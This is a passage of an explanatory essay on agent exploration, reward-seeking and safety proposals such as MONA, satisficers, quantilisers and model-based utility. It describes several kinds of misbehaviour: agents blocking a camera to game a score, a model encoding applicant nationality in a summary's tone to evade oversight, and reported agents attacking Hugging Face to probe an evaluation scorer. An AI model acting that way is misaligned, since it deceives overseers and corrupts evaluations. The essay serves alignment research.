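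### Exploring for reward alone

Burda and colleagues also ran the maze without the television. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while those that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The agent in the two-room example already knew that the other room might be rich. The maze agents without a curiosity reward had to learn from a reward they had never received, so training couldn't strengthen their search for it.

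Rentschler and Roberts got better results from reward alone. They expected exploration to require memory, a long horizon and a world whose hidden facts stay the same for a while, so they removed each in turn. Rewards collapsed without memory, but the three-option agent did about as well without a long horizon. The table shows what happened as the hidden facts changed more often. A score of 0 matches random choice, and 1 matches an agent that already knows the best option. The ε-greedy method usually picks the best option so far and otherwise picks one at random.

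| Average number of episodes before the hidden facts change | ε-greedy, three options | Thompson sampling, three options | Trained agent, three options | Trained agent, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.499 | 0.614 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.354 | 0.339 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.092 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.066 | 0.043 | −0.050 |

The trained agent scored higher than both standard exploration methods without any reward for exploring. Rentschler and Roberts explain that those methods are designed to do well in the long run, which leaves room for improvement over a limited number of tries. More memory did not always help. On the three-option task, the agent scored 0.792 with a window of 256 tokens and 0.704 with a window of 1,024.

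A high score is only indirect evidence of exploration, but the grid experiment also tracked where the agent went. Across ten trials on the same layout, the agent spent an average of 9.1% of its time in the holes during the first three episodes and 0.2% from the eighth episode on. It never reached the goal in the first three episodes but later did so regularly. Results varied a lot between trials. In some, the agent never found the goal, and in others it found the goal early by chance and then stopped exploring.

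Rentschler and Roberts trained the agents on records of random actions, so the agents did not have to explore to learn the value of exploring. They also filled the agent's context with random actions before each test. Their experiment shows that an agent can learn to gather information for the sake of reward if someone else supplies sufficiently varied training data, but not that an agent trained on its own choices would learn to do the same.

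Such an agent might not search for what it cannot see. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) studies agents trained to maximise total reward over a series of episodes, when exploring means giving up reward in the early ones. According to the paper, even the best existing methods got stuck and failed to explore. Its remedy is to separate learning to explore from learning to exploit.

The two-room example shows how this can happen. With ten steps and a one-in-five chance that the hidden room is rich, going there is better than staying only if the agent will come back when the room is empty. Until the agent has learned to come back, training therefore discourages it from going. Random training data could avoid this problem, because it includes trips and returns whether or not the agent would have chosen them.

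An optimal agent would explore in all these cases, but a trained agent may not, even with the right objective and a long enough horizon. This is because training can reinforce looking only after the agent has looked and benefited from it.

### Language models that stop looking early

Language models might avoid this difficulty, because they start with a lot of knowledge, including textbook knowledge about exploration. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested whether they act on that knowledge. They used the 2-, 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, Google's 2024 family of open models. The prompt described a room with coloured buttons, included an instruction to maximise total reward, and listed the model's earlier presses and their rewards. Each button had its own average reward, which the model could learn only by pressing it, and the model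 had 50 presses.

Given ten buttons, the smallest model tried four on average, and the two larger ones tried six or seven. They tried nearly all of these in the first ten presses, then settled on the best button they had found. Models of every size tried only about a quarter of the buttons when they didn't write out their reasoning before each choice.

The small and large models failed differently. When the record contained many repetitions of one button, the smallest model chose that button 96% of the time, even if its rewards were low. This is copying and hardly counts as pursuing reward. The largest model chose the repeated button only 14% of the time, but it strongly favoured whichever button had given the best rewards so far.

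Ignorance does not explain the largest model's behaviour. The researchers asked it to write out a standard exploration rule, which adds a bonus to a button's average payoff that is larger the less often the model has pressed it. The model then had to calculate the values and act on them. It identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. But even when the calculation was right, it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of these cases, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The introduction to the paper gives 64%.)

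Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models with reinforcement learning on the payoffs. This narrowed the gap between the reward the models earned and what they would have earned by always pressing the best button. The share of buttons the smallest model tried fell at first, then rose to 12 percentage points above where it started. Adding a bonus point during training for each button the model had not tried before worked better than training on the payoffs alone, raising the share from 50% to 70% and narrowing the reward gap further.

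The largest improvement came from making the models try every button once at the start. The 27-billion-parameter model then did almost as well as the standard exploration rule. It could use the information but did not collect enough of it unprompted.

Leaving a button untried is not always a mistake, however. With 20 buttons and 50 presses, trying each button once uses 40% of the presses, and the two larger models lost less reward in that test than the standard rule did. The researchers attribute this to the shortness of the test, probably correctly. But the number of presses is part of the problem the model has to solve, and an agent with few presses left should sometimes settle for the best button it has found.

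The researchers expected their findings to extend to larger models but did not test any. The results are good evidence that an agent can know how to explore and still not do it, but we can't infer much from them about how the much more capable agents of 2026 behave.

### From behaviour to objective

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

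If METR is right, the agents were looking for a hidden fact about how their score was produced, like the one Yudkowsky's agent would have to infer from its button presses. This is evidence that agents outside toy problems seek such facts, but it doesn't show that the score was their objective. An agent that wanted to do the task properly, but was unsure what counted as success, would also have a reason to find out how the scorer worked.

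Suppose an agent that wants a high score has a 90% chance of investigating its scorer, and an agent that wants to do the task as intended has an 80% chance. Seeing an agent investigate then multiplies the odds that it wants a high score by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. What the agent does with the information is stronger evidence. If the scorer checks only that a file exists, the first agent might have a 70% chance of submitting an empty file and the second a 5% chance. Seeing an empty file would then multiply the odds by 14.

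An agent's written reasoning can help, but it isn't decisive. The Gemma model worked out the right button and then pressed another one, so what a model writes can differ from what determines its action.

Researchers disagree about whether agents trained with reward pursue reward at all. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that we should not expect them to by default. During training, reward is a number that an algorithm uses to strengthen the computations that led to it. Training can therefore produce a network that chases hiders but has no internal representation of points. On this account, reward explains the agent's habits but need not be its goal.

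Turner's argument fits some of these experiments better than others. When playing, a hide-and-seek agent acts on its observations and memory, which do not include its score. The researchers use a separate network to estimate future reward only during training. The same is true of the plume-tracking agents. After training, neither kind of agent has a component that was built to calculate a score. Their behaviour may still be persistent and flexible. For example, the plume-trackers coped with odour patchier than any in their training.

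Rentschler and Roberts's agents, by contrast, receive their past rewards as part of their input. Each agent's network estimates the future reward of each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. If someone falsified the reward readings so that a bad option appeared to give high rewards, we should expect the agent to switch to it. In that limited sense, it does optimise its reward readings. But it had no way to alter those readings during training, so we can't tell from the experiment whether it would use one.

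The prompt explicitly told the Gemma models to maximise their total reward. If they pursue reward, they may be following that instruction, and they might pursue something else just as readily if told to.

Even the noisy television example is ambiguous. The agent might watch because it wants to be surprised. Turner would instead say that pressing the remote control earned reward during training, so the agent learned to press it. We could test this by stopping the training and giving the agent a new source of surprise, such as a machine that rolls dice. An agent that wants surprise in general should be drawn to the machine, while one that has only learned to change channels should ignore it.

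The main opposing argument, from Cohen, is that an agent facing many unfamiliar games has to work out what earns reward in each. The three-option task is a very simple version of this, since the best option changes and the agent can tell which it is only from the rewards. Such training does produce agents that follow the reward signal from one situation to another. But the agent could still treat rewards as evidence about which option is best, as a student uses marks to find out which answers were right.

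*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more sceptical about all such questions. It considers attempts to measure goal-directedness from behaviour and to find goals in a model's internal states, and concludes that neither gives an objective measure. This view clearly has some merit, because we can always describe an agent's past behaviour as the pursuit of several different goals. But two descriptions that fit the same past behaviour may predict different behaviour in the next case, as they do for the dice machine or the faulty scorer, and then an experiment can favour one of them. If they predict the same behaviour in every possible case, as with Alice's refusal to enter the simulation, choosing between them doesn't change what we should expect the agent to do.

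If an agent pursues reward, its behaviour also depends on which rewards it counts. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raised this issue in a February 2026 post about whether reward-seekers would respond to distant incentives, meaning rewards from outside the immediate training setting. Suppose an agent can earn one point now for finishing its task, but thinks there is a 1% chance that someone will later award it 200 points for leaving the task undone. An agent that counts only rewards from the present episode will finish the task, but one that also counts the later reward will leave it undone, because the expected reward for doing so is two points.

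If every reward in training came immediately, we could not use the training record to distinguish these two agents, but they would look for different things. The agent that counts distant rewards has reason to find out who might control its reward in the future and what they would want from it. The other agent has reason to seek that information only if it also affects the present episode.

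## What makes such an agent stop looking?

An agent stops looking when no plan that begins with another look is worth more than the best plan without one. Suppose a target is in a box with probability 0.5, and if it is there, each look has a 50% chance of finding it. The agent gains 10 points for finding the target and loses 0.8 points for each look.

| Failed looks so far | Probability that the target is in the box | Expected points from the next look |
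|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0.56 |

The agent gives up after three failures because a fourth look would, on average, lose more than it gained. At that point, there is still an 11% chance that the target is in the box.

Here the agent only has to compare the value of the next look with the points it uses, because every failure makes the following look less valuable. In other cases, judging one look at a time can make an agent stop too early. The agent that had to name the lamp's alcove gained nothing from one report by a sensor that was right 65% of the time, because a single report never changed its answer. But if the sensor's errors are independent, two reports of "B" in a row lower the probability of A from 0.7 to 0.40, and the agent then names B. Two looks together add 0.041 points on average, so they are worth taking if each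 uses 0.01 points.

In both cases, the agent stops because looking has a downside. Without one, the rule would never make the agent stop while another look might still improve a later choice.

### Modest goals

Soares argues that an agent with a small, achievable goal may not stop when it has achieved it. His example is the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia*, which Mickey Mouse sets to filling a cauldron. The broom gets its maximum score if the cauldron is full, and extra buckets earn nothing. But the broom maximises its expected score, so if it has resources to spare, it uses them to raise its confidence slightly, even when it is already 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full. The cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim, so the broom fetches more water.

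Bostrom makes a similar argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* about an agent whose goal is to make a million paperclips. After making them, the agent still can't be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it keeps counting and may build better instruments and more computers to help.

Both agents keep checking because their objectives don't penalize it, so neither breaks the stopping rule. Similarly, the agent defending its reward kept improving the defences because its objective ignored energy use. Even a tiny penalty would make a difference. If the broom had a 0.001 chance of having failed, and each check removed nine-tenths of the remaining risk, a penalty of 0.0001 points per check would make the broom stop after one check.

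A modest goal can even make the checking worse, because it leaves the agent with nothing better to do. Suppose an agent scores a point for every paperclip, without limit, and can make a hundred in the time that a recount takes. If the recount would recover only one missing paperclip on average, the agent makes more paperclips. Bostrom's agent gets nothing for a further paperclip, so it loses nothing by recounting. (The unlimited agent has a different problem, since it never stops making paperclips.)

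Designers could penalize checking, but the penalty has to cover everything they want the agent to conserve or protect. A penalty on time would limit how long the broom worked, but it would not discourage the broom from flooding the workshop quickly. Soares points out that Mickey's scoring rule leaves out many things he cares about, and a penalty written by Mickey could leave out the same things.

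### Doubt about the world and doubt about readings

Bostrom's argument depends on what the goal refers to. Suppose a machine counts paperclips and its display has just reached a million. Whether the agent has anything left to do depends on whether its goal is for a million paperclips to exist or for the display to read a million.

| The agent scores | Reason to continue |
|---|---|
| If a million paperclips exist at the end | The machine may have miscounted, or some paperclips may be lost |
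| If the display has ever read a million | None |
| If the display reads a million at the last step | The display may change before then |
| For every step on which the display reads a million | The display may change at any time |

The first objective is environmental, so an agent that is unsure about the paperclips is also unsure of its score. The other three are sensor-defined. Under the second, the agent has already received the only reading that affects its score, so it keeps its point even if the display was wrong.

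Under the last two objectives, the agent has a reason to protect the display. It may look for loose wires or for people who might reset the counter, but it has no reason to recount the paperclips unless a mistake in the count could change the display. Either agent could also lock the display at a million, if it could do so safely.

An agent that has stopped looking may start again. In the formal model, an agent knows its own history with certainty, but a real agent might doubt its memory. If it thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that it had misremembered the display, and looking again had no downside, it would look again. An agent with nothing left to gain is also indifferent between all its remaining actions, including harmful ones. It will do nothing only if its designers make inaction the tie-breaking rule.

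### A short horizon

An agent with a short horizon doesn't give up readings now for better ones later, which rules out most searching. It also rules out most useful long-term work. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep some of that work. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, the agent maximises

*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ,

where *r*ᴵ is its immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves its prospects. The agent ignores all rewards after the present step, so the only foresight that training rewards is the overseer's.

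The Google DeepMind paper "MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" proves that, at any step, a MONA agent can gain from controlling the present state, reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent can gain from controlling all of them. So the MONA agent still has a reason to mislead its overseer about its current action, but no reason to prepare a deception that would benefit it later.

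In one experiment, an agent on a grid had to push one of two blocks into a hole. It scored 1 for each block that went in and lost 0.01 on each step when none did. The episode ended when a camera detected a block entering the hole. If the agent first pushed a block into the camera's line of sight, it could then get both blocks into the hole and score twice. The second block raised its total score as long as it took fewer than about a hundred extra steps.

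Agents with long horizons learned to block the camera. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent pushed in a single block, as intended. With random errors added to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even when the errors were large, agents with some horizons did it without blocking the camera.

This is good evidence about sensor tampering but only indirect evidence about searching. The agents followed policies computed from a complete model of the grid, so they had nothing to find out.

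Two other experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much they covered. Ordinary training produced trivially easy tests and code that did badly on a separate, better set of tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on the separate tests.

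In the second, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training produced a model that hid nationality in the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. This model scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality. The MONA model reached roughly the best score possible without that knowledge, and changing the nationality on the form did not affect its decisions.

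The protection depends on how the overseer determines approval. In a variant of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made the decision, and the approval was based on the score of the result. The model being trained learned to pass the nationality to the frozen copy through the tone of the summary. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether an action seems good to the overseer, not on how it turns out.

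In the two-room example, this would move the decision to search from the agent to the overseer. With ten steps left, going to the hidden room is worthwhile if the chance that it is rich is above 0.154. If the agent estimates that chance at 0.2 and the overseer at 0.1, the overseer values going at 1.72 points and staying at 2.0, so the agent stays. If the overseer's estimate were also 0.2, the agent would go, even though its own horizon is a single step.

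MONA's drawback is that the agent cannot learn good plans that the overseer fails to appreciate. The researchers give the example of a move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later called it brilliant. A MONA agent would probably not have learned it. MONA also does not prevent tampering that takes a single step, such as pressing a button beside the lens, and it does not guarantee that a model won't pursue a multi-step trick because of other parts of its training. In 2025 the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

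### A cap on the score

Another proposal is to build a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan that is good enough. "Good enough" can mean at least two things, which affect searching differently.

The designers might cap the score itself, so that the agent maximises the expected value of min(*U*, *k*), where *k* is the cap. The agent is still a maximiser, and until it reaches the cap it behaves like the broom, working to make reaching it ever more certain. With a sensor-defined objective, however, a cap can make the agent stop looking. If an agent scores for flashes up to a maximum of two, no further reading can raise its score after the second flash, whereas an agent scored on paperclips in the world, up to a million, can always doubt its count.

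Alternatively, the agent might accept any plan whose expected score reaches a target, so its behaviour would depend heavily on where the designers set the target. In the two-room example with ten steps and a one-in-five chance that the hidden room is rich, staying has an expected score of 2.0 points and going has an expected score of 2.24.

| Target | Plans that qualify |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | Staying and going |
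| 2.2 | Going only |
| 3.0 | Neither |

With a target of 2.0, the definition doesn't determine whether the agent searches, and with a target of 3.0, it doesn't determine what the agent does at all. Designers who don't know what is available can't easily choose a target that leads to a sensible amount of searching.

Stuart Armstrong raised the best-known objection to satisficers in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (October 2011). A maximiser of *U* can be expected to get at least as much *U* as a satisficer in the same position, so a satisficer that can modify itself has an easy way to reach its target by becoming a maximiser. If that modification is simple and reaching the target without it is complicated, the satisficer may well find the modification first.

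One reader of the post gave an example. A contestant on a game show tosses a coin and gets 8 paperclips if she loses. If she wins, she can take 9 paperclips or refuse them and get 10. Her target is an expected 9 paperclips. As a satisficer, she would accept the 9 when offered, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. As a maximiser, she would hold out for 10, so she expects 9. She can therefore reach her target by becoming a maximiser before the toss. Other readers replied that a satisficer that chose its whole strategy in advance could decide to refuse the 9 without modifying itself.

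"Want" is too strong as a general description, because a satisficer that already expects to reach its target is indifferent to whether it changes. That indifference is still a problem for a safety measure, since satisficing rules out only the plans that score too low and allows every other plan, including building a maximiser. The title of Armstrong's 2015 follow-up post, *Satisficers' undefined behaviour*, perhaps describes the problem better.

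Designers of a satisficer also give up any result better than the cap. They accept this loss to restrain the agent, but the definition of a satisficer doesn't ensure that the agent will be restrained.

### Choosing at random among good actions

Jessica Taylor's quantiliser specifies how an agent chooses among acceptable actions. Taylor developed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research organisation, and presented it at a workshop in 2016. The designers start with a base distribution γ over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. A *q*-quantiliser ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction *q* of that distribution, keeping their relative probabilities.

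As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, this limits the expected cost of anything the score leaves out. For any cost *c* that is never negative,

E[*c*(*a*) | quantiliser] ≤ (1/*q*) · E[*c*(*a*) | γ].

The quantiliser makes no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base distribution γ. Expected cost is the sum of each action's probability times its cost, so it is also at most 1/*q* times what it was under γ. A 0.1-quantiliser has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantiliser at most 100 times.

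We can apply this to the warehouse camera that had four ways to keep an orange crate in its picture. Suppose human operators would react to whatever passes (which scores 40 points) 60% of the time, search (97.5 points) 30% of the time, set up mirrors (136 points) 9.9% of the time, and fix a photograph over the lens (140 points) 0.1% of the time. Suppose also that the photograph does 1,000 points of harm that the camera's score leaves out.

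| *q* | Chance of the photograph | Expected score | Expected score minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitates the operators) | 0.1% | 66.9 | 65.9 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 136.0 | 126.0 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 136.4 | 36.4 |
| 0.001 (maximises) | 100% | 140.0 | −860.0 |

The 0.1-quantiliser gets 97% of the maximiser's score and is a hundredth as likely to tamper. With each row below that in the table, the score barely rises and the expected harm grows tenfold.

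Quantilising also limits obsessive checking. If a person would recount the paperclips a thousand times with probability one in a million, a 0.01-quantiliser would do so with probability at most one in ten thousand. MIRI gives the same reply to Armstrong's objection that building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice. If building one is very unlikely under the base distribution γ, a quantiliser will rarely do it.

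Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) explains why the random choice matters. An agent that instead maximises its score minus a penalty for unusual actions still settles on one best action, and if that action does hidden harm, the agent causes all of that harm every time. Taylor proved that the quantiliser gets the highest expected score of any strategy that never makes an action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is under γ.

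The guarantee assumes that whatever the score leaves out can only be harmful. Carey considers other cases. If hidden losses have a known limit, plain maximising may be better. If hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, quantilising guarantees nothing, and the only safe policy is to imitate the operators. For example, the operators' rare actions might include one with a huge hidden benefit and another with an equally huge hidden cost. These cancel out under γ, but the quantiliser's top fraction might contain only the harmful one.

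The bound also weakens when the agent decides repeatedly. Suppose tampering takes three steps and an operator would take each independently with probability 1/100, so the operator tampers once in a million tries. An agent that quantilises each step separately with *q* = 0.1 can make each step ten times as likely, and so tamper once in a thousand tries. The forum post *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm, so computing such a policy isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

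A quantiliser gives up actions that people would almost never take. If no operator would ever look in the loading bay, it won't look there either, however good the evidence that a delivery has arrived. It is useful only where a moderate improvement on human behaviour is enough and somebody can supply a suitable γ. Carey left open whether any important real task meets these conditions, and GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* page describes the quantiliser as more a theoretical tool than a buildable design.

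### Scoring the agent's model of the world

The last proposal removes the reward for tampering and leaves the agent with a reason to keep looking. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, has the agent learn a model *m* of its environment and then score the states in that model. The score for a history *h* is

*u*(*h*) = Σ(*z*) *P*(*z* | *h*, *m*) · *u*ₘ(*h*, *z*),

where *z* is a possible history of the model's internal states. The agent's readings affect the score only as evidence about those states. A reading that the agent has faked is no evidence, so faking it gains nothing.

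In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent can observe a switch that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores a point for each step on which it correctly predicts the switch's value. By watching the switch, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, which averages 0.875 points per step. If it overwrote its own readings instead, it could only guess and would average 0.5, so it leaves its sensor alone.

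Hibbard argues that the agent has to keep observing its environment because it needs sharper estimates of the environment's state to raise its score. He adds that such agents may also try to improve their ability to observe. An agent can stop looking only when the environment is fully predictable and its model of it is accurate.

This reason for looking applies only when the agent can use what it learns, as in Good's theorem. In Hibbard's example, the agent's score depends on a prediction, which better information improves. Suppose instead that the agent scores a point if a man called John Smith is healthy, and believes with probability 0.8 that he is. If it looks, it has an 80% chance of learning that he is healthy and a 20% chance of learning that he isn't, so its expected score is still 0.8. Looking would raise that score only if the agent could act on the answer, for example by calling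 a doctor.

In practice, an agent that can act on what it learns has an objective about its environment, so the argument about the broom applies to it. Getting the right sensor reading is no longer enough for it to stop, because the reading could always be wrong. Hibbard's method redirects the agent's search from the sensor to the world.

Scoring states does not always prevent tampering either. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows that some functions of the state directly reward self-delusion. To avoid this, the score must depend only on the part of the state that the agent's delusions leave unchanged. For example, if the modeled state includes the picture inside the camera, an objective could score whether that picture shows a crate, and the agent could satisfy it by putting a photograph of a crate over the lens.

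Hibbard argues from two examples and does not prove that any broad class of agents will leave its sensors alone. The approach doesn't limit what an agent can achieve, but its designers have to describe what they care about before they know what the agent's model will contain, and they need enough prior knowledge of the environment to do it. In his later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard acknowledges that errors in the model become errors in the objective, and that any learned model is only an approximation.

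The agent's model may also contain nothing that matches the designers' description. If the agent has learned about many people but can't identify John Smith among them, Hibbard expects it either to fail or to keep exploring to try to find him. If John Smith doesn't exist, nothing the agent observes will complete the search.
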